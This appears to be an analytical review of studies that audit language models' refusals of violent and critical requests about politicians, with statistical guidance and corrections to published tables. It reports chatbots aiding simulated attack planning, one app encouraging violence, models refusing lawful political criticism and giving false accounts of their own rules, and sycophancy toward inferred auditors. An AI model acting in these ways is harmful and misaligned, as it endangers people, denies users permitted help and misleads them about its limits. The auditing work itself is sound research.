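The app may also have learned something about the user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual test prompts, but that this partly reflected the models' inferences about who was asking. To limit such effects, Wang and colleagues used new accounts, switched off memory, opened a new chat for every question and sent both versions within seconds of each other. A name-swap audit of an app should take the same precautions. If a tester runs all the requests about Biden on Monday and all those about Trump on Friday, an unannounced update in between could look like political bias.

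### Paired tests and mixed models

Some templates provoke far more refusals than others, which can hide a gap between names. Sending every template with both names helps if the analysis compares the two answers to each template. Suppose a tester sends 100 different templates, once with politician A's name and once with politician B's. The model refuses both versions of 84 templates and neither version of six. Of the remaining ten, it refuses nine only for A and one only for B.

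If the names made no difference, each of those ten splits would be like a coin toss, and a result at least as lopsided as nine to one, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is called *McNemar's test*. A tester who ignored the pairing and compared 93 refusals with 85 using Fisher's test would get a p-value of about 0.11 and miss a difference that the paired test detects. With several repeats per template, the tester can instead calculate A's refusal rate minus B's for each template and treat each difference as one observation.

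An audit of many politicians usually needs a *mixed-effects logistic regression*, which analyzes all the answers together. It works with the odds of a refusal, meaning the number of refusals for each answer that isn't one. A refusal rate of 94% is odds of 15.7 to 1, and 89% is odds of 8.1 to 1, so the *odds ratio* is about 1.9. A simple version of the regression is:

log(odds of refusal) = baseline + effect of party + adjustment for the politician + adjustment for the template

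The effect of party is a *fixed effect*, a number that the tester wants to estimate. The adjustments for each politician and each template are *random effects*. They are included because one senator may attract more refusals than party would predict, and one template may be unusually harsh. The tester assumes that these adjustments vary around zero, as if the politicians and templates had been drawn from larger groups, and uses the regression to estimate how widely they vary.

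Without the adjustment for the politician, 5,000 answers about one Democrat and one Republican would look like overwhelming evidence about the parties, though they are evidence about only two people. To compare the parties, an audit has to include more politicians, however many answers it collects about each one.

Adjusting for the template matters if the tester wants to generalize beyond the questions tested. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes an AI model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all similar questions. Mixed models can estimate performance on all similar questions more precisely than simple averages can, but they require more assumptions.

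Averaging over several models can hide bias, just as averaging over politicians can. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), models judged moral dilemmas, and the language of the story had almost no effect on average because some models became harsher when the story was in Chinese and others became more lenient. An audit should therefore report each model's results as well as the average.

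### When the model refuses nearly everything

Most of the models that the Oversight Board tested refused almost all violent requests, which leaves little room for a difference between names (a *ceiling effect*). If a model's average refusal rate for two politicians is 97%, the gap cannot exceed six percentage points, because neither rate can go above 100%. Detecting a difference between refusal rates of 99% and 98% would take about 2,300 independent answers per name, even though the model would write twice as many violent verses about one politician as about the other.

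Blanket refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for uneven treatment in the Abboud study, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. Those refusals don't show how the model treats the two sides when it does answer.

Labelling errors also matter more when a model refuses almost every request. Suppose a model refuses 980 of 1,000 requests and the judge labels 97% of answers correctly, the accuracy that the Oversight Board reported for its classifiers across all its requests. The judge will mislabel about 29 refusals as violent verses and correctly identify about 19 of the 20 real ones, so around 60% of the supposed verses will be refusals. People can read all 48 or so of these answers to find the errors.

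Milder templates, such as the pie in the face, would make a gap easier to detect, but that gap might not carry over to death threats.

### Testing many names

A p-value below 0.05 is weaker evidence of a real difference if the tester has made many comparisons. Ten politicians form 45 pairs. Even if a model treated all ten alike, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about two of those pairs on average, and the tester could publish the more striking one. Trying several models, templates and definitions of refusal creates more chances for a false alarm.

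The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a result would need a p-value below about 0.0011. Five refusals against none, in ten tries each, would no longer be significant, and the tester would need at least eight against none. A less strict method, which Wang and colleagues applied to 63 comparisons, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. Both methods work only if the tester counts every comparison, including unpublished ones.

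A tester who finds a pair with a striking gap should test it again with fresh answers. The gap will often shrink, because chance probably helped that pair stand out. Running a comparison in which the true difference is zero also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by comparing two samples from the same model. A name-swap audit could collect two separate batches of answers about Trump and compare them as if they were about different people. If such comparisons show a significant difference much more than 5% of the time, the analysis underestimates how much answers vary by chance, and its comparisons between Trump and Biden are unreliable too.

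## Tests across countries: violent satire and arguments for violence

The Oversight Board's July 2026 study is the most direct large test of how models handle violent requests about real leaders, but it compares countries rather than parties. Most of the ten models it tested refused nearly every violent request, so the useful evidence comes mainly from the two that didn't, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast.

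### How the Board ran its test

The Oversight Board tested whether models refuse more often when a request concerns a country that punishes criticism of its rulers. It compared five countries that do, which it called restrictive (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), with five it called permissive (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Each country had four targets: a named leader such as Donald Trump, a high office such as "the President", a governing institution or ruling party such as Britain's House of Lords or China's Communist Party, and the government as a whole.

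Each target went into seven templates, two of them violent. One asks for a satirical limerick that depicts or endorses violence against the target, and the other asks for a reasoned argument that such violence is justified. Two more ask for criticism without violence, in the form of a protest flyer and an ordinary satirical limerick. The remaining three ask for a yes-or-no opinion of the target. With five repeats, this makes:

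10 models × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 7 templates × 5 repeats = 14,000 requests

Technical failures cost the Board 476 answers and left 13,524. About 4,000 of the requests were violent, or 400 for each model. The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. (The Board's short names for them are loose. Going by the full version names, its "Claude Sonnet 4" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its "Claude Opus 4" is Claude Opus 4.1.)

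Reviewers at the Oversight Board labelled 1,090 answers by hand, and the Board used these labels to build seven automatic classifiers, one for each template. When the request was for an argument for violence, an answer counted as a refusal if the model said that it couldn't respond or that violence couldn't be justified, so even a thoughtful essay against political violence counted as a refusal. The classifiers were 97% accurate on a further 390 answers, which covered all seven templates. If those answers were typical of the whole, only about 110 were answers to violent requests, and the model complied in about eight of them, which is too few to show much about how well the classifiers recognize violent text.

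The Board sent every request in English from an Australian internet address. It warns that it used few prompts and that its results may not hold for other versions of the same models. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and one of Meta's models was in the test. The Board commissioned an outside review from Duco Advisors, a consultancy, and says Meta had no role in the research.

### Laws against insulting rulers

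Defamation is a crime in 160 countries, according to a UNESCO count that the Oversight Board cites. Some countries also have *lèse-majesté* laws, which punish insults to royalty, or *desacato* laws, which punish disrespect towards public officials. In Thailand, insulting the king is punishable by three to fifteen years in prison. The Board considers such laws incompatible with the main UN treaty on civil and political rights.

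Many countries have laws like these but don't enforce them, so the Board looked for active enforcement. As a rough guide, it used the free-expression scores of Freedom House, a US organization that rates countries' political freedom. Freedom House rates all five restrictive countries "not free" and all five permissive ones "free". This approach put two monarchies, Japan and the UK, in the permissive group and three others, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia, in the restrictive group.

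The two groups differ in much more than their insult laws, however. None of the restrictive countries is a free democracy, and models' training data probably contains far more English-language mockery of American and British leaders than of Cambodian ones. Because the Board chose countries from the two extremes, it can't separate the effect of an insult law from the other effects of authoritarian government.

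There is also less reason to expect insult laws to matter for violent requests than for ordinary criticism. A limerick mocking the king is legal in Britain and a crime in Thailand, but permissive countries also criminalize threats to a leader's life, as the US does with threats against presidents.

### Who wrote the violent material

Overall, the models refused more than 90% of the violent requests. Six refused over 97%, and the Oversight Board gives rates of 96% for Gemini 3 Pro, 91% for Llama 4 Maverick, 73% for Grok 4 Fast and 72% for Gemini 3 Flash. By a rough calculation, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash produced about three-quarters of all the violent answers.

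Gemini 3 Flash and Grok refused at almost identical rates but complied with different requests. In 46% of tries, Gemini 3 Flash argued that violence was justified, so it can have written only about 10% of the violent limericks requested. Grok made the argument in 18% of tries and wrote 35% of the violent limericks. Neither model refused any request for a nonviolent flyer or limerick, so their refusals were due to the violence, not the mockery.

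The Board found no significant link between a country's speech laws and refusals of violent requests. Its mixed-effects regression estimates that the odds of a refusal were 1.25 times as high for restrictive countries (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.64, p = 0.12). As the Board describes it, the regression allows each of the ten models its own baseline refusal level but estimates a single effect of speech law for all of them, so it can easily miss a large effect in one model.

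Grok showed such an effect, refusing 61% of violent requests about permissive countries and 89% of those about restrictive ones. With about 200 requests in each group, that is roughly 78 violent answers for permissive countries and 22 for restrictive ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even after discounting the repeats. The Oversight Board saw no meaningful difference in any other model.

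Grok wrote violent limericks about permissive countries more often than about restrictive ones, by at least 26 percentage points. It complied with 11% of violent requests about restrictive countries, and half of those requests were for limericks, so it wrote at most 22% of the limericks requested about those countries. It wrote 35% of the limericks overall, so it must have written at least 48% of those about permissive countries. For arguments in favor of violence, the same figures are consistent with a gap in either direction, so they don't show whether Grok justified violence more readily against autocrats than against elected leaders.

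Grok may not have been responding to the speech laws. The Board doesn't break Grok's violent answers down by country, and one or two countries could account for much of the gap. Recent attacks on leaders probably don't explain the gap. A gunman killed Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, and another wounded Trump in 2024. If Grok were more careful about countries with recent attacks, these two attacks should have raised its refusal rate for the permissive group, but that group had the lower rate.

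### Two totals that seem to have changed places

The Oversight Board writes, in both its report and the web version, that the models refused 94% of violent requests about permissive countries and 92% of those about restrictive ones. By those totals, the models refused slightly more often for leaders in permissive countries, but the regression's odds ratio is above 1, which means more refusals for restrictive countries.

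The results for individual models also conflict with the totals. If each model contributed about the same number of answers, the average for the nine models other than Grok would be:

permissive: (10 × 94 − 61) / 9 = 97.7%

restrictive: (10 × 92 − 89) / 9 = 92.3%

Those nine models would then have refused about five points more often for permissive countries, although the Board says that only Grok showed a meaningful difference. If the totals are swapped, the nine average 95.4% for permissive countries and 94.6% for restrictive ones, which is consistent with the rest of the report. The Board therefore appears to have printed the two totals the wrong way round. This doesn't affect its conclusion that the link was not significant, but anyone who quotes the 94% and 92% will probably get the direction wrong.

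Grok's figures also have a smaller mismatch. The average of 61% and 89% is 75%, but the Board gives 73% for Grok overall. Technical failures could explain the difference if enough of the lost requests were about restrictive countries.

### What the study leaves out about individual politicians

The tests named only one leader per jurisdiction and no opposition politicians. The US targets included Trump but no Democrat, so the results can't show whether a model protects one American party.

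The Oversight Board also didn't analyze the named leaders separately from the offices, institutions and governments. It included offices to reduce the effect of differences in fame. Comparing "Donald Trump" with "the President" would have been informative, because both refer to the same man and only one uses his name.

Even a separate analysis could have detected only the largest gaps, because each model gave at most ten violent answers about each named leader (five limericks and five arguments). Six of the ten models would typically have refused all ten requests.

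The Board ran its test in March 2026 and used Shigeru Ishiba as the leader for Japan, but he had stopped being prime minister in October 2025. A model with an older knowledge cutoff might still have treated him as the current prime minister.

### Criticism without violence

Refusals of the flyers and ordinary limericks had a much clearer association with speech laws. The models refused 14% of these requests for permissive countries and 34% for restrictive ones, and the regression gives an odds ratio of 8.63 (confidence interval 2.75 to 27.10). The table omits two of the ten models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, which also refused over 97% of violent requests.

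| Model | Refused violent requests | Refused flyers and limericks: permissive | Refused flyers and limericks: restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 97% | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | over 97% | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | over 97% | 16% | 59% |
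| GPT-5.2 | over 97% | 23% | 24% |

Grok shows no gap in the last two columns because it wrote everything, but it had the largest gap on violent requests. Several other models had large gaps on criticism but responded too uniformly to violent requests for a gap to appear there. A test with only one kind of request could therefore have missed the gap in Grok or in these other models, depending on the kind chosen. GPT-5.2 is a better example of even-handedness because it refused about a quarter of the flyers and limericks in both groups.

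The Oversight Board also gives flyer results for some of the named leaders. The table shows how many of five requests each model refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
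| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni (Cambodia) | not given | 5 | 5 |

With five tries each, small differences aren't meaningful, but a split between none and five is hard to attribute to chance. The models didn't treat all the countries in the restrictive group alike. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, though Turkey was in the sample because it enforces laws against criticizing its authorities. Both models consistently avoided criticizing Xi and the Thai and Cambodian kings.

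The models often cited rules they didn't follow elsewhere. In one refusal about Xi, Gemini 3 Pro said it didn't produce protest flyers or attacks on specific world leaders, yet it wrote all five flyers against Trump. For the Thai king, it cited *lèse-majesté* laws, which don't bind a user in Australia. According to the Board, every model except Grok and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes said it couldn't create material against particular leaders and at other times created it.

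### Six rows that seem to have the wrong labels

Taiwan was an exception among the permissive jurisdictions, with the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and limericks, above one of the restrictive countries. China claims the island, so models may treat any request about Taiwan's government as sensitive. The Oversight Board compares each model's refusal rate for Taiwan with its average for the other four permissive countries, but six of the ten rows in its table appear to name the wrong model.

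The clearest sign is Gemini 3 Flash. The text says that it refused none of these requests, while its row gives a refusal rate of 25% for Taiwan. The other rows can be checked by working out the average for all five permissive jurisdictions:

(4 × average for the other four + Taiwan) / 5

| Name on the row | Other four | Taiwan | All five | The text's rate for that model | Model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
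| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4% | 1% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.6% | 25.0% | 7% | 0% | DeepSeek-V3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 4% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 1% | 7% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.4% | 25.0% | 23% | not given | GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.2% | 42.5% | 31% | 23% | GPT-5 mini, by elimination |

The numbers are probably right, because the ten rows average 13.6%, which rounds to the 14% in the text. They also fit the models if the models are listed alphabetically, but the names are in the order of the Board's list. Someone may have sorted one column and not the other.

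The apparent mistake affects comparisons between companies. As printed, the rows suggest that Google's Gemini 3 Flash is reluctant to criticize Taiwan's government and that DeepSeek's models show little reluctance. With the names corrected, DeepSeek-V3 has the 22-point gap and Gemini 3 Flash has none. The largest gaps, 35 points for Claude Opus 4 and 40 for Claude Sonnet 4, are in rows that seem to be labelled correctly.

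### Protecting rulers or protecting users

Nicolas Suzor, a law professor and Oversight Board member who helped lead the research, concludes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models are somehow reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive governments. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the finding censorship and a real problem. He contrasts it with the Federal Trade Commission's worry that AI companies secretly train ideological distortions into their models, which he considers speculative. The Oversight Board is more careful about causes, saying the pattern could come from training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or some combination of these.

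A less sinister explanation is that the models refused because the content could get users imprisoned. Several refusals mentioned the danger to people involved, and the flyer template gave grounds for this concern by opening with a statement that there is a protest in the target country. A request for a flyer against the Thai king at a protest in Thailand reasonably suggested that the user was there, and the model probably had no information showing that the request came from Australia.

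This weakens one of the Board's main examples, in which a model won't help people in Brisbane protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. None of the seven templates describes that situation. Fortune (2026) similarly reports that American models sometimes behaved as though authoritarian countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere, but the flyer request, read literally, implies that the user is inside the country. The ordinary limerick is a fairer test because it doesn't mention a protest. Models generally refused it less often than the flyer, as one would expect if some of the caution was about users' safety.

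Concern for users can't explain everything. It doesn't justify telling them that a general rule forbids criticizing leaders when no such rule is in force, and it has little to do with Grok's violent limericks, which don't mention protest.

The Associated Press emailed several of the companies when the study came out and got no immediate replies (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

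### Moving the same request to another country

A cleaner experiment would change only the country. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, which used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The invented places serve the same purpose as placebo names.

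Four models from Chinese developers refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. For four American models, the rates were 22.9%, 0.0% and 0.3%. One Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, gave a practical plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

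Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or to organize other people. The American models refused almost nothing except requests to organize people in China, which fits a concern for users' safety. The Chinese models refused much more, including, on average over all three settings, 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone and 54% of requests to organize people in support of a government.

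Language also changed the result. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and the foreign democracies shrank from about 62 points to about 20. The models deflected the request without openly refusing it in 23% of the Chinese answers, compared with 2% of the English ones. The Oversight Board's English-only test could have missed such differences.

This experiment gives stronger evidence than the Board's that the country itself can change an answer, because the rest of the request stays the same. But Liu and colleagues left out violence so that models wouldn't have another reason to refuse. The gaps they found might disappear in violent requests that nearly every model refuses.

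In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% and GPT-4o refused none. This shows that refusal rates differ between developers, but because every question was about China, it can't show whether any model treats Chinese leaders differently from other countries' leaders.

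Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, moved censored material between countries on a larger scale. Their dataset, Politically Sensitive Prompts (PSP), has 3,600 prompts. Half come from tweets that the platform removed or governments asked it to withhold. The other half began as prompts on subjects sensitive in China, such as Tibetan independence and the Hong Kong protests. A language model rewrote these for other settings, including the US, France, Russia, Italy and Israel.

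This swap changes much more than a name. Italy has no close equivalent of Tibet, so the rewriting model had to find a different controversy and write a different request about it. If a model refuses the Chinese version and answers the Italian one, the country may be the reason, or the Italian request may be milder. The prompts cover political controversy in general, and Yadav and colleagues don't report results for the violent ones separately.

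The seven models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, refused between 20% and 63% of the prompts outright. To separate censorship from ordinary caution, Yadav and colleagues also asked each model whether it could answer questions about a prompt's general topics. They counted a refusal of this mild question as censorship and concluded that Llama 3.1 8B, with a rate of 26.7%, was among the models that actively censor.

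That figure depends on leaving out most of Llama's answers. It refused 3.45% of the mild questions, partly refused 0.31%, answered 9.14% and gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to the other 87.11%. Yadav and colleagues excluded the nonsensical replies:

3.45 / (3.45 + 0.31 + 9.14) = 26.7%

Llama refused in about 3.5% of all its answers, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. The small model mostly failed to understand the question, which is weak evidence of censorship.

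The conclusion about countries is just as shaky. Yadav and colleagues found that the models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and complied most often with those about the US and France. They describe these differences as statistically significant, yet conclude that refusals "do not differ across countries". They seem to mean that a model that refuses often for one country also refuses often for the others, which can be true even if every model refuses more for China than for France.

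## Tests across parties: refusals, jokes and threats

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the natural follow-up to the Oversight Board's study, a test that puts rival politicians from one country into the same violent templates. Researchers who study political bias often leave out violence, as Liu and colleagues did. Those who study violence mostly want to know which chatbots are dangerous, and they rarely pair their targets by party. The evidence about parties therefore comes from tests that involve violence but lack matched pairs, and from paired tests of milder requests.

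### Help with planning an attack

The best-known test in which users threaten named politicians is *Killer Apps*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published in March 2026. CCDH, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, ran it with CNN in late 2025. The testers played troubled teenagers in 18 scenarios, nine set in the US and nine in Ireland (Hart, 2026, *Chatbots encouraged 'teens' to plan shootings in study*). Some scenarios involved assassinating a politician, and others involved attacks on schools, religious targets or a healthcare executive.

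Each conversation had four prompts. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* explains that the first two suggested the user had violence in mind and the last two asked for practical help. The testers tried everything twice, which gives:

10 chatbots × 18 scenarios × 2 requests for help × 2 runs = 720 answers

The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12% of cases. The chatbots differed widely. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted 100% of the time and Meta AI 97%. Claude refused 49 of its 72 requests (68%).

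Snapchat's My AI refused 54% of the time, according to *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, but ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases, so it refused at most 39% of the time. If the underlying models were similar, Snapchat's instructions or filters probably explain the difference. One app might then treat politicians differently by party even if the other doesn't.

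Bearing Arms' *Researchers Say AI Chatbot Encouraging Violence* (2026) names two of the politicians: Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, and Mary Lou McDonald, who leads the Irish opposition party Sinn Féin. They are not a matched pair, since they differ in country and sex and are both on the left. Schumer's closest match would have been John Thune, who led the Senate's Republicans when the test ran, but the press coverage mentions neither Thune nor any other Republican. The summary also lists bombings of political parties among the scenarios without saying which parties, and it reports results by chatbot, not by target.

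Even if every Democrat had a Republican counterpart, the test would be too small to compare them. Suppose a chatbot refused all four requests about Schumer and none of the four about Thune. The four requests about each man come from only two conversations, and a chatbot that refuses one request will probably refuse the other in the same conversation. Fisher's exact test should therefore compare conversations (two of two refused for Schumer, none of two for Thune), which gives a p-value of about 0.33. Counting the eight answers separately would give about 0.03 and make the difference look significant.

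The politician's name also appears in only some of the prompts. In the conversation about McDonald, the user named her when expressing a grievance and when asking where her office was, but not when asking about weapons. Whether the model refused the weapons question depended on whether it connected that question with the earlier messages. Claude sometimes made the connection explicit by listing the user's earlier questions in its refusal. To study party bias, a tester would need to analyze the requests that name the politician separately from those that don't.

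Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters, was the only chatbot tested that encouraged violence. It did so in seven cases, including one in which it suggested beating up Schumer. This is weak evidence of hostility to Democrats, because it also encouraged violence against a health insurance executive and school bullies. According to Gizmodo, the testers were talking to a character from the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*, whose violent persona may have contributed.

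Some of the coverage obscured the political part of the test. Bearing Arms reports that DeepSeek's sign-off, "Happy (and safe) shooting!", ended a conversation about McDonald. The Irish Examiner's article, from the *Guardian*, opens by saying that a chatbot wrote this to a would-be school shooter, though it gives the political context further down.

OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading" and said that it had since updated its model to detect and refuse violent requests more reliably. Google said that the testers had used an older model. One reasonable criticism is that the test counted some ordinary public information as help. Slides from Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU site, list maps of schools and political offices among the information that chatbots provided, and such maps are harmless in most conversations. CCDH would answer that the users in the test had already revealed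 a violent purpose. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, which introduces a different benchmark, credits *Killer Apps* with extensive expert validation and human annotation.

These objections affect the overall rate of assistance more than a comparison between politicians, since a tester could apply the same strict or lenient standard to both. The underlying problem persists in newer models. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that all four of the most-used platforms gave government watchdogs proposals for a terrorist attack.

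### Rival politicians in other harmful requests

The closest test to a cross-party name swap with violent prompts used disinformation instead. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) asked models to write disinformation about 50 named members of the UK Parliament. A false story about drug possession, like a threat, can harm the person named. If a model would write such a story about only one party's politicians, it would give the other party's politicians more protection.

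Refusal rates for the 50 MPs roughly followed a bell curve, with 64% of the MPs within one standard deviation of the average, close to the 68% in a perfect bell curve. This suggests that the models did not single out a small group of MPs for special protection, but average refusal rates could still differ between parties. If two equally large parties each have bell-shaped refusal rates and their averages are one standard deviation apart, the combined curve has a single peak and looks much like an ordinary bell curve.

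The researchers then grouped the MPs by party and gender and compared how three models ranked the groups by how much they were protected. The median rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The rankings were largely consistent across models, so the differences between groups were probably not just noise. But since each group combined a party with a gender, the correlation can't show which of the two mattered. Stories accusing MPs of colluding with China or possessing drugs also drew more refusals than some others.

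Models can also refuse a harmless request about one candidate and answer it about another. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favorably voters would rate the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Claude 3 Haiku gave figures for Donald Trump but declined to for Kamala Harris. Its stated reason, that it avoided partisan predictions, applied equally to both.

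Party bias could be the cause, but so could the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic trained Claude 3 Haiku on data up to August 2023, when Trump was already running for president and Harris was not. In its refusal, the model called the exit poll questions "hypothetical", and a question about Harris's presidential candidacy would have seemed hypothetical in 2023. A tester could check by asking about a Republican who entered the race after the cutoff, or by stating in the prompt who the nominees were.

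### Jokes with the roles reversed

Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether models protect some targets of jokes more than others, though their targets are social groups rather than politicians. They ran three experiments on models from five developers. The first reversed the speaker and target of each joke. It used 80 templates and 33 identities to produce 48,400 requests, plus 13,200 in which only the target had an identity.

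The models consistently refused more often when the speaker came from the more privileged group. The table shows the increase in refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White person about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Man about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
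| American about a Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except Grok's on sex, nationality and profession. But Kim and colleagues picked the pair with the largest gap in each category, so the figures for nationality and profession probably overstate the typical gap. Grok treated engineers and janitors almost the same, yet its gap on race was larger than Claude's, so a small gap in one category doesn't show that a model is even-handed in general.

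The requests without a stated speaker made it possible to separate the speaker's effect from the target's:

speaker effect = refusal rate for A joking about B − refusal rate for a joke about B with no speaker given

Saying that the speaker was straight raised Claude's refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 points. Saying that the speaker was blind lowered refusals by an average of 15.6 points across the pairs tested. A tester could measure the same difference for politics by requesting a joke about Trump with and without saying that the speaker is a Democrat.

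In the second experiment, the models read a finished joke and judged the speaker's intentions. Four hundred of the jokes mentioned no social group. When an able-bodied speaker told one of these to a disabled listener, the models called the intent malicious 46.2% of the time, compared with 21.4% when the roles were reversed. The rate was 51.5% when a wealthy speaker told the joke to a poor listener and 31.2% when a poor speaker told it to a wealthy one.

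The gaps were larger when the joke disparaged a group to which neither person belonged. The models labeled jokes about Chinese people malicious 73.1% of the time when a White speaker told them to a Black listener, and 44.3% of the time when a Black speaker told the same jokes to a White listener. Kim and colleagues argue that the identities of the speaker and listener should not affect these judgments, since the joke insults the same third group either way.

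In the third experiment, the models played the listener and reacted to the joke. GPT-4o then scored each reaction from 1 to 5 for how well the listener took the joke and how strongly they objected to it. In some pairs, the speaker was the listener's boss and the two differed on all ten of the study's social dimensions. GPT-4o's own reactions in these pairs scored 3.8 for objection when the boss was the privileged one and 2.3 when the listener was. Because the pairs differed on sex, race, wealth and six other dimensions as well as political ideology, this result doesn't isolate the effect of ideology.

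If a model is more lenient towards jokes about people with more power, it should treat rival party leaders of equal rank alike, and be more willing to joke about a sitting president than about a backbench senator, whichever party each belongs to. If the model protects Harris more than Trump, the reason may be her sex and race rather than her party. A tester could check this by adding Biden and a Republican woman of similar rank to the comparison.

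The comparison with violent requests is looser because the templates that Kim and colleagues print as examples ask for mockery and stereotypes, not physical harm. A joke about women's intelligence also insults women in general, while a joke about Harris might concern only something she did in office. The study makes it plausible that a politician's sex and race affect refusals of violent jokes, but it does not estimate how large the effect would be.

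### Finding threats and abuse in other people's posts

A chatbot company or social network may also use a model to flag abusive posts. In *The Unequal Treatment of Demographic Groups by ChatGPT/OpenAI Content Moderation System* (2023), David Rozado put the names of many groups into the same negative sentences and sent them to OpenAI's moderation system. The system flagged comments about liberals as hateful more often than identical comments about conservatives.

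Rozado's test swapped names across political groups, but it used insults to groups, not threats to politicians. The correct flagging rate is also hard to determine. OpenAI's definition of hate covered race, gender, religion and several other traits, but not political affiliation. Under a strict reading, the system should never have flagged a plain insult to either side as hate, so the gap came from errors that affected one side more. OpenAI has since replaced the system, and Rozado's figures are weak evidence about its successors.

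In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave seven moderation systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems gave identical content markedly different scores, which is another reason not to generalize from one system. One company's filter could favor a party while another's favored its rival or neither.

To test how a model handles threats, an auditor would need real threats and harmless lookalikes, such as political hyperbole, about politicians from both parties. The harmless posts are needed to show whether the model flags too much. A filter that flags every violent word near a Democrat's name would catch all the threats against Democrats and seem protective, but it would also remove far more harmless jokes about Democrats than about Republicans.

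Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, measured violence in political comments written by GPT-4. They took Reddit discussions from the 2016 US election, half from a forum for Trump's supporters and half from one for Hillary Clinton's, removed the last comment from each thread and asked GPT-4 to write a replacement. In one version, GPT-4 imitated the real author, using their earlier comments. In two others, it played an invented supporter or opponent of the forum's candidate, and in a fourth it received no information about the author.

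The simulation covered 5,488 comments from the Trump forum and 5,220 from the Clinton forum, with five runs of each version. GPT-4 also labelled the results and classed about 1% or less of them as violent in every version. At that rate, a single run would contain at most about 50 violent comments per forum. Cirulli and colleagues don't give separate rates for violence against the two candidates.

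The low rate is unsurprising, because nobody asked for violence. Even when GPT-4 played an opponent of the forum's candidate, fewer than 30% of its comments were against that candidate. The study shows that violence was rare in this model's ordinary partisan comments, but not how the model would have responded if a user had requested a threat.

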